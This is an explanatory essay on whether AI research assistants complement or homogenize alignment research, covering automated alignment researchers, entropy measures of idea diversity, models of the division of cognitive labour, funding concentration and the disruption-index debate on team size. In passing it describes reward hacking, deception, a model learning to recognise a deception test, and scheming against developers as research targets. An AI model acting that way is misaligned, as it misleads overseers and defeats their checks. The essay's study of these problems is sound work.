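# AI research assistants and the diversity of ideas in alignment research

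## What would it mean for AI to complement or homogenize alignment researchers?

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers and users intend, and of checking that they do. People did all of this work for most of the field's history, but as of late 2026 AI systems suggest ideas, write much of the code and, in some projects, run the experiments from start to finish. These systems may complement human researchers by bringing abilities and ideas that the researchers lack. They may also homogenize the research by drawing people towards the same few ideas, because many researchers consult the same few models. Both can happen at once, so individual pieces of work could get better while the field's work as a whole becomes less varied.

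### What alignment researchers work on

Many alignment projects start from a single flaw in a model's behavior. A sycophantic model, for example, abandons a correct answer once the user states a mistaken belief. To fix this, a researcher needs tests that measure how often it happens. The researcher then assembles training examples that reward keeping the correct answer, retrains the model on them and runs the tests again, along with tests of mathematics and general knowledge to check that the model hasn't become worse at other tasks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set up ten problems of this kind in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, including deception and reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way people score its work instead of doing what they want.

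Other projects study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, as they may one day have to. Researchers use a small-scale version of the problem, in which a weak model supplies the training labels for a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues score a method by the "performance gap recovered". The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Weak-to-strong supervision is therefore outcome-gradable, meaning that a computer can score success automatically.

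Some of the work has no such score, such as figuring out how to get a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the report, or deciding what a test of honesty should measure. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, calls this conceptual research and separates it from empirical research, which is designing and running experiments towards a goal that somebody has already specified. He expects empirical research to be easier to automate because conceptual research lacks a verifiable signal of progress. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, similarly argues that humanity has a good record of evaluating normal science, but that people mostly have to evaluate conceptual work by thinking about it, which is a weak check.

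### What AI does in this work in late 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the use of AI changed inside the company. Between 2023 and 2025, staff copied short pieces of code from a chatbot. They then used coding agents that edited whole files, and in 2026 agents run the code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

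In October, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the rise may come from better choices about what to delegate, since the mix of tasks also changed. Results also vary widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 75% failure rate on complex inference coding, the software that runs a finished model. These figures describe AI research in general, but they are a fair guide to empirical alignment research, which Cotton-Barratt notes requires very nearly the same capabilities.

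Alignment researchers use AI in ways that range from asking a chatbot for suggestions to running an automated alignment researcher (AAR), an agent that proposes methods, runs the experiments and revises the methods by itself. Wen et al. and Chen et al. both gave teams of AARs the problems described above, and in each case people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

It is less clear how far AI also supplies the ideas. Anthropic found that its model Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. The company also asked various models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on a detour. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, rated the suggestion from the best model of April 2026 above the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, compared with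 51% for the best model of November 2025. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the increase between models is more informative than either percentage alone. According to The Rundown AI, when OpenAI researchers were asked about certain ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for Astra's successor.

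### Complementarity, substitution, homogenization

Complementarity is the case in which a human and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. If q stands for the quality of the result, the condition is

q(human + AI) > max[q(human), q(AI)].

This standard is demanding because it compares the pair with the *better* partner working alone. Suppose a researcher's proposal would score 5 out of 10, the AI's would score 7, and their joint proposal scores 6. The researcher has gained a point by using the AI, but there is no complementarity because the AI would have scored higher without the researcher.

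Substitution is the case in which the AI alone does at least as well as the researcher alone, and adding the researcher doesn't improve the result. Whether AI complements researchers or substitutes for them depends on the task. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of research agents that create benchmarks, found that people still play a pivotal part, above all in coming up with ideas, which points to complementarity. When Chen and colleagues started AARs from human researchers' ideas, the agents did about as well as those that chose their own direction. That looks more like substitution, at least for choosing a method once people have fixed the benchmark.

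Homogenization is a fall in the variety of ideas across a group, regardless of how the quality of each idea changes. Because it happens to a group and not to a single researcher, comparing one researcher with one AI can't detect it.

Suppose ten researchers each propose a fix for sycophancy. Working alone, they come up with ten different methods, which score between 3 and 6 points and average 4.5. Each of them then consults the same assistant, whose own best proposal would score 6, and all ten proposals rise to 7. Every researcher-assistant pair has done better than either member would alone, so all ten pairs show complementarity. But eight of the proposals are now versions of the method the assistant tends to recommend, and only two researchers have kept to something else, which leaves three methods instead of ten. If the assistant's favoured method later turns out to fail in long conversations,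 all eight projects that use it will fail.

Each of the ten acted sensibly and has a better proposal than before. The loss of variety becomes visible only when someone compares the proposals. A laboratory could also replace all ten people with ten agents and assign each agent a different method, which would substitute AI for researchers without reducing the number of methods. Whether AI complements researchers and whether it homogenizes the field are therefore separate questions, and evidence that AI improves individual work doesn't answer the second.

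### Where a field can lose variety

Researchers can become more alike in the problems they choose, the methods they try, the way they interpret results and the way they word their papers. These roughly match four of the six phases into which the research group Epoch AI divides AI research, and which OpenAI used to classify its agents' output: decide, design, analyze and communicate. (Building and running, the remaining two, mostly carry out choices that people or agents have made elsewhere.)

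The choice of problems shapes the research that follows. If ten teams try ten methods for curing sycophancy, deception still goes unstudied. AI could narrow this choice by being better at some problems than at others. AARs need a score to improve, and Chen and colleagues point out that they can't work on a failure that has no benchmark. If researchers favour the problems where AI is most productive, the field would therefore drift towards what it can already measure. Wen and colleagues expect instead that if agents take over the well-specified problems, people will have more time for vaguer and riskier ones. That would broaden the choice of problems only if researchers and their funders actually used the time that way.

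AI's existing influence on the choice of what to research can be underestimated, because one sentence of advice can decide a year's work. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, and people there still set the priorities, but the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. When these scientists explored research directions, they often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When they had a specific research question, they typically brought the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. The study covers academic science broadly, and alignment researchers may behave differently.

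A loss of diversity is easiest to observe in methods, because several people or agents can work on the same problem and their attempts can be compared. Wen and colleagues use the term "entropy collapse" for what happens when many parallel agents converge on a few directions, as their own AARs did when nobody assigned them different starting points.

Interpretation is harder to observe. Suppose a retrained model stops lying in a test of deception. It may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the test. Two researchers who disagree about this will design different follow-up experiments, so their disagreement is useful. If both ask the same assistant what the result means, they may well settle on the same reading, and counting the methods they use would not reveal the change. Interpretation matters most when someone has to combine many results. *Automated alignment is harder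 than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the final product of an automated research programme as an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that the next AI system is not scheming (secretly working against its developers).

Uniform wording matters least, because ten papers that present ten different methods in the same assistant's prose are duller to read but still give the field ten methods. Reading and writing also make up much of the use, accounting for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages in the data of Liao and colleagues. Using AI for reading is riskier than using it for writing, because a summary of the literature can influence both which problem a researcher chooses and how they interpret a result. Uniform prose can still distort researchers' measurements of the variety of ideas.

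### Measuring variety

The simplest measure is the share of duplicates, which is the number of ideas that repeat an earlier one divided by the total. Among the ten researchers it rises from 0 to 70%, since seven of the eight similar proposals repeat the first. Someone has to decide how similar two ideas must be to count as the same, and requiring more similarity gives a lower share.

Measuring the distance between embeddings avoids a yes-or-no decision. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Ten proposals form 45 pairs, and the average distance across those pairs indicates how spread out the proposals are. In the example, 28 of the pairs lie inside the group of eight, so the average falls. But embeddings also reflect topic and style, so ten distinct methods written in one house style can look closer together than they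 are. Language model outputs can also look more varied than they are. Rios-Sialer (2026) observes in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that a model's outputs can use a broad vocabulary and still convey essentially the same meaning.

Shannon entropy measures how evenly ideas are spread over categories. Its formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of ideas in a category and the sum runs over all the categories in use. The result is in bits. If every idea falls into one category, H is zero. If nine agents work on nine different directions, each p is 1/9 and H = log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, the highest value that nine agents can reach. Now let the nine agents crowd into three directions, six in one, two in another and one in the last:

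| Direction | Agents | p | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.667 | 0.390 |
| B | 2 | 0.222 | 0.482 |
| C | 1 | 0.111 | 0.352 |
| All | 9 | 1.000 | 1.22 bits |

Raising 2 to the power H converts bits into the equivalent number of equally used directions. For 3.17 bits, that number is 9. For 1.22 bits, it is about 2.3, even though the group works in three directions. The ten researchers in the earlier example fall from 3.32 bits to 0.92, which is equivalent to 1.9 equally used methods.

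The maximum entropy depends on the number of agents (2 bits for four agents), so entropy can fall merely because agents stop working. Wen and colleagues, who tracked their AARs this way, left out the late stages of the runs, when fewer than five agents remained.

None of the three measures accounts for the quality of ideas, which has to be assessed separately. Nine hopeless ideas in nine categories have the maximum entropy of 3.17 bits. A wider spread of ideas also doesn't guarantee that a group finds better methods. Across the ten alignment failures that Chen and colleagues studied, the agents' scores kept rising while the entropy of their ideas stayed roughly flat, with a slight decline, and the breadth of the search did not correlate with the results.

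Entropy also depends on the choice of categories. Suppose the six agents in direction A all use self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs, but in three different ways, with two agents using each. Counting these as three separate directions raises the entropy for the same nine agents from 1.22 bits to 2.28. Grouping all nine under "training methods" lowers it to zero. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort ideas into eleven families, while Chen and colleagues had it draw up a separate scheme for each alignment failure, so the entropy values from the two studies are not comparable.

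Rios-Sialer adds that grouping treats all members of a group as equally rare, and argues that diversity has meaning only relative to a context, which the people concerned must specify. In the sycophancy runs of Chen and colleagues, for example, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on non-sycophantic answers that it had written itself. Grouping them by training method puts almost all of them together and ignores any differences in the data or in the extra techniques that agents added.

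## Why does a research field need variety, and how much does alignment research have?

Chen and colleagues found in their experiments that broader searches did not lead to better methods, so variety needs an argument in its favour. Philosophers of science have worked on one since 1990, mostly with small mathematical models. A mixed community does better than a uniform one in some of these models and worse in others. Which models fit alignment research depends partly on how the field already divides its work.

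### Why ten sensible choices can make a poor plan

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can photograph it with X-rays, or build models and guess. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any single chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. They never find the structure, because only model-building would have worked for this molecule.

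Kitcher gives each method a return function, which is the probability that the method delivers the answer if n people work on it. The probability is zero with no workers, rises as people join and levels off at a ceiling, because extra labour can't rescue a method that was never going to work. Suppose ten researchers want to detect when a model is lying, and they can choose between two methods with these returns for n and m workers:

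P(A) = 0.6(1 − 0.6ⁿ)

P(B) = 0.3(1 − 0.6ᵐ)

One person working alone has a 24% chance with A and a 12% chance with B, so A is the better bet for each of them. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − P(A))(1 − P(B)):

| People on A | People on B | A works | B works | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% |
| 9 | 1 | 59.4% | 12.0% | 64.3% |
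| 7 | 3 | 58.3% | 23.5% | 68.1% |
| 6 | 4 | 57.2% | 26.1% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 55.3% | 27.7% | 67.7% |

The tenth person on A adds only a quarter of a percentage point to A's chance, while the first person on B adds twelve points to B's. Moving one researcher would help the group even if B's ceiling were 2% instead of 30%. (Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, so he adds their probabilities. Six and four then give 83%, and that is still the best split.)

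Researchers who each pick the most promising method end up in the first row. Kitcher suggests that ambition can correct this. Suppose that when a method succeeds, everyone who worked on it has an equal chance of winning a prize. With all ten on A, each has about a 6% chance of the prize, and the first to move to B would have 12%. People keep moving until seven are on A and three on B, when nobody gains by switching. The group's chance of success is then 68.1%, close to the maximum.

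For this to work, researchers must know roughly how promising each method is and how many others are pursuing it. Kitcher accepts that this is an idealization. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg, who describes his own work on the subject in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, have criticized Kitcher's model, partly because real scientists see only what some of their colleagues are doing. This gap also matters for AI advice, because an assistant that correctly recommends A to each researcher could do better if it knew what the others were doing.

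### When news travels too fast

Researchers usually have to estimate how likely a method is to work from their own and other people's experiments. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in 2007 and 2010. In his models, researchers choose between two methods. They try the one they currently believe is better, then revise their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

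Suppose an established method works 50% of the time and a new one 55%. A team that tries the new method ten times has about a one-in-four chance of seeing four successes or fewer. If everyone hears of that result at once, everyone may go back to the established method. Nobody would then be testing the new one, so no further evidence could correct the mistake. If each researcher hears from only two neighbours, the bad news spreads slowly, and some people are still testing the new method when better results arrive. In Zollman's simulations, fully connected communities settled on a method fastest but more often chose the worse one.

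Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected that bacteria caused them, but a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in stomach tissue, and most researchers dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren finally showed in the 1980s that bacteria live there and cause ulcers.

Stubbornness can protect a second option just as slow communication does, because people who start with strong beliefs keep testing an unfashionable method after a few bad results. But a community with both may never agree. Zollman therefore argued for transient diversity, in which a community stays divided long enough to test its options and then converges.

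Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to real science. For *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the models over a wide range of settings. Sparse communication helped only when the problem was hard to learn about, with few researchers, little data in each round and a small difference between the methods. Otherwise, well-connected communities were about as reliable and settled on an answer sooner. They add that a community can rarely tell which situation it is in, so "share less" is poor general advice. They still consider the benefit of transient diversity robust across models.

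In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino and colleagues reach a similar view from a wider set of mechanisms. They argue that habit, misunderstandings and sparse networks can each improve a group's final answer by keeping several candidate solutions under consideration for longer. A field could therefore share every result immediately and still protect variety in other ways, such as paying some people to continue with the less popular method.

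### Do diverse groups beat the best individuals?

Kitcher and Zollman treat researchers as interchangeable except for the method they use. In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page studied what happens when people differ in how they solve problems, and proved a theorem often summarized as "diversity trumps ability".

In their model, each person has a fixed way of improving a solution and gets stuck at some point. Group members take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, until nobody can improve the result. Say there are four designs for a lie detector, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Ana can turn either of the two worst designs into the 3-point design, but can't improve that one. Ben can't improve the two worst designs, but he can turn the 3-point design into the 4-point one. If they are equally likely to start from any of the four, Ana averages 3.25 points and Ben 2.75. Two people who think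 like Ana still average 3.25, while Ana and Ben together always reach 4.

The theorem needs several conditions:

- No single person finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever the group is at a solution that isn't the best, somebody in the population can improve it.
- One way of solving problems has the highest average score.
- The groups are large enough, and they come from a very large pool of people.

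Under these conditions a randomly chosen group will, with probability one, outperform an equally large group made up of the pool's best individuals.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem proves very little. In a large enough pool, the "best individuals" are all copies of the single best problem-solver, so the theorem compares one person's skills with everybody's. Because it also assumes that somebody can always improve on a solution that isn't the best, the group with everybody's skills is certain to reach the best one. Random groups still won in Hong and Page's simulations, which had no such copies, but Thompson attributed this to the random selection rather than to diversity.

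In 2019, Daniel Singer replied to the point about randomness. He deliberately assembled groups to cover as many different problem-solving steps as possible, and they did well. Patrick Grim and colleagues found a more important limit the same year. Hong and Page's simulated problems are so irregular that skill at one part of a problem is almost no help in predicting skill at another. When Grim's team made the problems smoother, so that skill carried over, groups of the best performers could win.

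Thompson is right that the theorem can't show that diverse teams are better in general, because its assumptions rule out most of the cases where they would be worse. The example of Ana and Ben still illustrates that a second person's value to a group depends on where the first one gets stuck. For alignment research, the practical issue is how far skill transfers from one problem to another. If researchers who are good at fixing sycophancy are also good at detecting deception, a group of the best performers may be hard to beat.

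### When variety is a cost

In the two-method example, each additional person on a method adds less than the one before. Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass, where the first few people achieve little and progress speeds up once enough have joined. If M people are enough to bring a method to its ceiling p, its return for n people, up to M, is

P(n) = p(3n² − 2n³/M)/M².

Take the same ten researchers and the same ceilings of 60% and 30%. If each method needs only four people, putting six on A and four on B brings both methods to their ceilings and gives a 72% chance that at least one works. If each method needs twelve people, putting all ten on A gives a 56% chance, while the six-four split gives only 35% because neither team is large enough. A small field that divides its people among several large projects may therefore finish none of them.

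Variety is also wasteful when people already know the best approach and only need more people to carry it out. If a laboratory has a reliable test for deception and twenty models to run it on, having ten people invent alternative tests will delay the work. Kitcher notes a related exception for urgent decisions. In his model, there are two rival theories, and backing the wrong one does as much harm as backing the right one does good. If acting immediately is valuable enough in that model, everyone should back the theory that is more likely to be right.

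A field can also remain divided after the evidence has settled the matter. In *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2023) weigh the benefits of mechanisms that preserve alternative theories against the delay they can cause in agreeing on one that works. They think the more promising ways to promote variety include using funding to coordinate research topics, requiring companies to share their research, and supporting scholars whom their field tends to ignore. After a second approach has had a fair trial, ending its funding is easier than persuading a stubborn researcher to abandon it.

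Variety matters more in some parts of alignment research than in others. Running established safety tests on each new model needs labour and consistency more than originality. The case for trying several approaches is much stronger for supervising systems far more capable than people, because nobody yet knows how to do it.

### How alignment researchers divide their work

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. It found 2,182 papers on AI safety, a category that includes research on misuse as well as alignment. Three of the 19 subject areas account for 72% of these papers: interpretability, which examines the internal workings of models (35%); red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (19%); and training methods that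 improve a model's behavior (18%). Scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise very capable systems, has 113 papers, or 5%. Scheming and deception together have 14, and AI control, which tries to get safe work out of a model that may be hostile, has two.

These counts have an entropy of 2.8 bits, so the 19 areas provide as much variety as about seven equally used ones. The evidence is more uniform than the topics, since 94% of the papers rely on automated metrics and about 1% study people. Researchers in the field therefore already strongly favor what a computer can score.

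Much alignment research appears in company reports and forum posts rather than conference papers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an Arb Research project, covers forum posts and sorts a year's work into research agendas, or clusters of projects with similar aims or methods. The field looks far more varied in this review than in Silva's data. The review lists more than 70 agendas, from debate between AI systems to mathematical theories of agency. The largest, attacks on current models, has 57 of roughly 770 listed outputs, and half of the agendas have eight or fewer.

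The difference comes partly from finer categories and partly from the review's purpose. It is a guide for people who want to know what exists, so it gives small agendas generous space. (It is also imperfect. A reader from AE Studio, a company whose work it covers, complained that one entry had correct links but titles that a language model seemed to have invented.)

Staff numbers show much more concentration than either list. The review estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on iterative alignment, the repeated adjustment of a model's outputs, which most large companies do when they train their assistants. Its website estimates 2 to 20 for weak-to-strong generalization, the problem that Wen and colleagues gave to their agents. By these estimates, iterative alignment has at least 25 times as many staff, but the review lists only 18 outputs for it and four for weak-to-strong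 generalization. Some of the 500 do ordinary product work, so the estimate may overstate the amount of research.

For their 2025 *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of 105 research areas. The highest-rated areas included tests for specific dangerous capabilities, the study of how abilities emerge as models grow, and the oversight of AI agents. Most of these are ways to get early warning of a problem. The experts' priorities only partly match what conferences publish. Silva, for example, found just 11 papers on tests for dangerous capabilities.

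Worries about narrowness came before the current research agents. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers collected from about 125 alignment researchers in spring 2024. They generally did not think that existing work covered the plausible approaches well, or that the field was on track to solve alignment. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability and least enthusiastic about theory. They also predicted each other's preferences accurately, so the community shared a view of which approaches were promising.

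Berg and colleagues work at AE Studio, which pursues neglected approaches and so has an interest in the finding. They also recruited almost all respondents through one forum. Still, Kitcher's model would lead us to expect this pattern, in which people can see that a field is too narrow but each has good reason to stay with the most promising work.

### Who pays for the research and who does it

Grants come from very few sources. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024, according to its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Manifund, a smaller funder, estimates in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* that Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants were $400 million in 2025 and expects them to reach $1 billion in 2026. Over the same period, it expects Longview Philanthropy's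 grants to rise from $60 million to $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation's from zero to $250 million. Manifund's figures are best guesses, and they may count some money twice because funders give to one another.

*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) argues that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much as almost any other funder in AI safety, and that the real danger is how much grantees depend on it. If Manifund's estimates are right, the next two largest funders are catching up, and Coefficient Giving's share of the three funders' combined total would fall from 87% to 63% in one year. But more money from these three won't necessarily buy more variety, because they may all favour the same work.

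A second funder can matter even if it gives very little. In August 2023 four people distributing money through Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a group that studies how a model's internal structure develops during training. Timaeus later merged with another organization, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, that funder's largest AI safety grant so far (Manifund, *Regranting in 2026*, 2026). *Regranting in 2026* is a fundraising appeal, which naturally features successes, but the example fits Kitcher's model, in which a less popular method needs support until enough people work on it to show results. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors could provide this support by moving a whole team to the method at once, and a large grant has much the same effect.

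The papers come from many more places than the grants do. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, accepted 2,328 safety papers between 2019 and mid-2026. MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, led 48 of them, more than any other organization but only 2% of the total. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. About a quarter of the papers had a confirmed link to a dedicated safety organization or funder, and that share has been falling as university researchers enter the field. These figures understate the companies' influence, since mentors pass on their views of which problems matter and companies decide which models outsiders can study.

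### Too scattered or too crowded?

Some researchers think alignment is too divided for its results to add up. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety and on AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination. In their network of authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two camps. Just 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the camps, so contact depends on a few people. Removing the 200 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within one camp to 90%.

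In Zollman's models, weak connections between groups can preserve variety, but only if the groups are testing the same options. Safety and ethics researchers mostly ask different questions, so their separation does little to preserve competing answers, and it can keep useful results from reaching people who need them.

Standards of evidence differ too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study that checked ten papers for practices common in safety engineering, such as testing a system under the worst conditions it might meet. None of the papers on interpretability or on training from human feedback did worst-case testing. Ten papers are too few to establish how common a practice is, but differing standards matter for Kitcher's argument because he assumes that everyone can recognize a correct answer once somebody has found it. If the four people pursuing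 method B succeed and the six on A don't accept their evidence, the field gains nothing from dividing the work.

Others think the field is too concentrated on a few ideas. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* objected that the organizers had invited people who already shared an outlook, given them memos by central figures in that group, and then presented their agreement as the view of the field's leaders. The commenter estimated that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. That figure is one person's guess, but this process could make a community look more united than it is and then help make its members think more alike.

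Alignment research can be both too crowded and too scattered. Most of the papers and people are in a few areas, but research groups have different standards of evidence and little contact with each other. More variety would help with the crowding but could make the scattering worse, unless the new approaches came with results that other researchers could check.

AI contributed little to either problem, but someone who simply compares the field before and after AI research assistants could easily blame AI for both. In Silva's data, the share of safety papers about understanding models fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025 as researchers turned to attacking and constraining chatbots. The share about agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what agents are and how they choose, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. This happened because other areas grew, not because theorists left. The percentages correspond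 to about six of only 34 safety papers in 2020 and about eight papers in 2025.

In Kitcher's argument, the number of people working on an approach matters more than their share of the field, because a method's chance of success depends on how many people work on it, not on how many work elsewhere. The later years of the record are also harder to interpret than the early ones because many researchers were using chatbots by 2023, and the record has few papers from before then to compare with.

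## Do small teams produce more disruptive work, and does an AI count as a team member?

Kitcher's model covers how many people should pursue each approach, but not whether they should form one team or several. The largest body of evidence on team size comes from citations. Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They concluded that small teams tend to disrupt science with new ideas, while large teams tend to develop already popular ones. If they are right, a researcher who works with AI agents instead of colleagues might keep a small team's tendency to introduce new ideas, or might shift towards developing popular ones, as large teams do.

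### Scoring disruption from citations

Wu and colleagues used the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had designed for patents. The index compares what later authors cite. If they cite a paper without the work it built on, the paper has displaced its predecessors. If they cite it together with that work, it has developed them. The formula is

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ)/(nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ),

where

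- nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references,
- nⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references,
- nₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

D runs from −1 for a paper that purely develops earlier work to 1 for one that purely disrupts it. Suppose 30 later papers cite only a new paper on lie detection, 10 cite it together with its references, and 60 cite only the references. Then D = (30 − 10)/(30 + 10 + 60) = 0.2.

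A score of 0.2 is exceptionally high. When Wu and colleagues asked 20 scholars to name disruptive papers, the papers they named averaged 0.215, which is in the top 2% of all papers. Most papers score very close to zero because nₖ is so large. In *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) found that a typical paper's most cited reference has 119 times as many citations as the paper itself. They argue that D therefore mainly measures whether a paper displaces that one reference, rather than how original it is in general. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, and its most cited reference is a rival model by Pauling and Corey that turned out to be wrong.

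### What small teams did differently

In the 2019 study, 8.6% of solo papers were in the most disruptive 5% of all papers, compared with 1.4% of papers with ten authors. But ten authors were more likely than one to produce a heavily cited paper. As teams grew from one member to 50, disruption fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 50 for software and 30 for patents.

To test whether small teams seem more disruptive because bold people prefer to work alone, Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same person, allowing for the year and broad topic. Disruption still fell as that person's teams grew. They attribute most of the effect to people moving between small and large teams. But a scientist may also choose a small team because an idea is risky, and comparing papers by the same person can't rule that out.

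Solo authors and small teams also cited older and less popular work than larger teams did. About 7.2% of solo papers were among the 5% of papers with the oldest references, compared with 1.6% of papers by ten authors. Larger teams searched more broadly, and unusual combinations of sources became slightly more common up to about ten authors, then much rarer.

Wu and colleagues draw on earlier research about groups to suggest several reasons why small teams produce more disruptive work. People in large groups come up with fewer ideas, reject outside views more often and tend to neutralize each other's opinions. A large team also needs steady money and success to support itself, so it has more to lose from failure. But being small doesn't seem to be enough, because small teams with grants from several major government agencies were as likely as large ones to develop existing ideas. This may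 be because reviewers are cautious or because applicants commit themselves to a safe plan. Either could affect alignment research too, where a few funders provide most of the grants.

Only engineering and computer science consistently departed from the pattern. Researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, but the database covered only journals. The AI safety papers that Silva counted all came from conferences, so the 2019 study's evidence is weakest in the part of science closest to alignment research.

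### Do long reference lists explain the result?

Larger teams tend to cite more references, and the length of the list affects D even if the idea in the paper stays the same. The lie-detection paper can get very different scores:

| What happens to its reference list | nᵢ | nⱼ | nₖ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 10 | 60 | 0.20 |
| The authors add references that 10 of the first 30 papers also cite | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
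| The authors add a famous paper that 300 other papers cite | 30 | 10 | 360 | 0.05 |
| The database loses the whole list | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Missing reference lists are a real problem for disruption scores. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, re-examined a well-known claim that science has become less disruptive. They found 972,161 papers with a perfect disruption score of 1, which a software bug had hidden from the original charts. In a similar database, 97% of the papers with that score had no recorded references, yet 93% of a sample of these papers had references in the original document. When papers with perfect scores were excluded, the decline almost disappeared. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the claim with a statistical model that treats papers without references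 separately.

That argument is about change over time. Missing reference lists can't explain most of the team-size pattern, because it also appears among papers with at least five recorded references. Long reference lists raise a more serious objection. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, compared two formats of the journal *PNAS* that differed mainly in length. Articles in the longer format had 39% more references and scores closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference in scores. In 7.8 million articles from many journals, larger teams came out slightly more disruptive after controlling for references and citations. But the difference between two authors and 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations, which Petersen and colleagues consider noise. They also object to reporting percentiles, because so many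 scores lie near zero that a tiny change in D can move a paper past millions of others. This makes a drop of 70 percentiles look more dramatic than it is.

Petersen and colleagues counted only the citations from a paper's first five years. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) reran the group's models and got the same result with five years of citations, but the advantage of small teams returned with ten years or more. They attribute this to small teams' papers taking longer to win recognition.

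Huang and Xie reopened the dispute in October with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026). They analysed 47 million papers and randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as short as solo authors'. Larger teams then scored higher, whether the count covered two years of citations, 30 years or all of them, so the five-year window can't be the whole explanation. But random deletion can itself raise D by removing the one predecessor that later authors keep citing, and it removes more references from large teams' papers than from small teams' papers.

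Huang and Xie also proposed a new measure, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. On this measure, disruption rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new measure also distinguishes prizewinning papers from ordinary ones much better than D does.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied that the new measure makes nearly all successful papers look disruptive. If N papers cite the new paper, a of them also cite the reference, and b others cite only the reference, the score for that reference is

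d = (N − 2a)/(N + b).

Suppose a paper has 100 citations and one of its references has 30. Even if all 30 papers that cite the reference also cite the original paper, d = (100 − 60)/100 = 0.4. A reference with fewer than half the paper's citations can't produce a negative score, and most reference lists contain many such references. For example, a 1995 physics paper extended the recent discovery of Bose–Einstein condensation, an unusual state of matter, from rubidium to sodium. It scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel papers with negative scores on the original index, 106 have positive scores on the new one.

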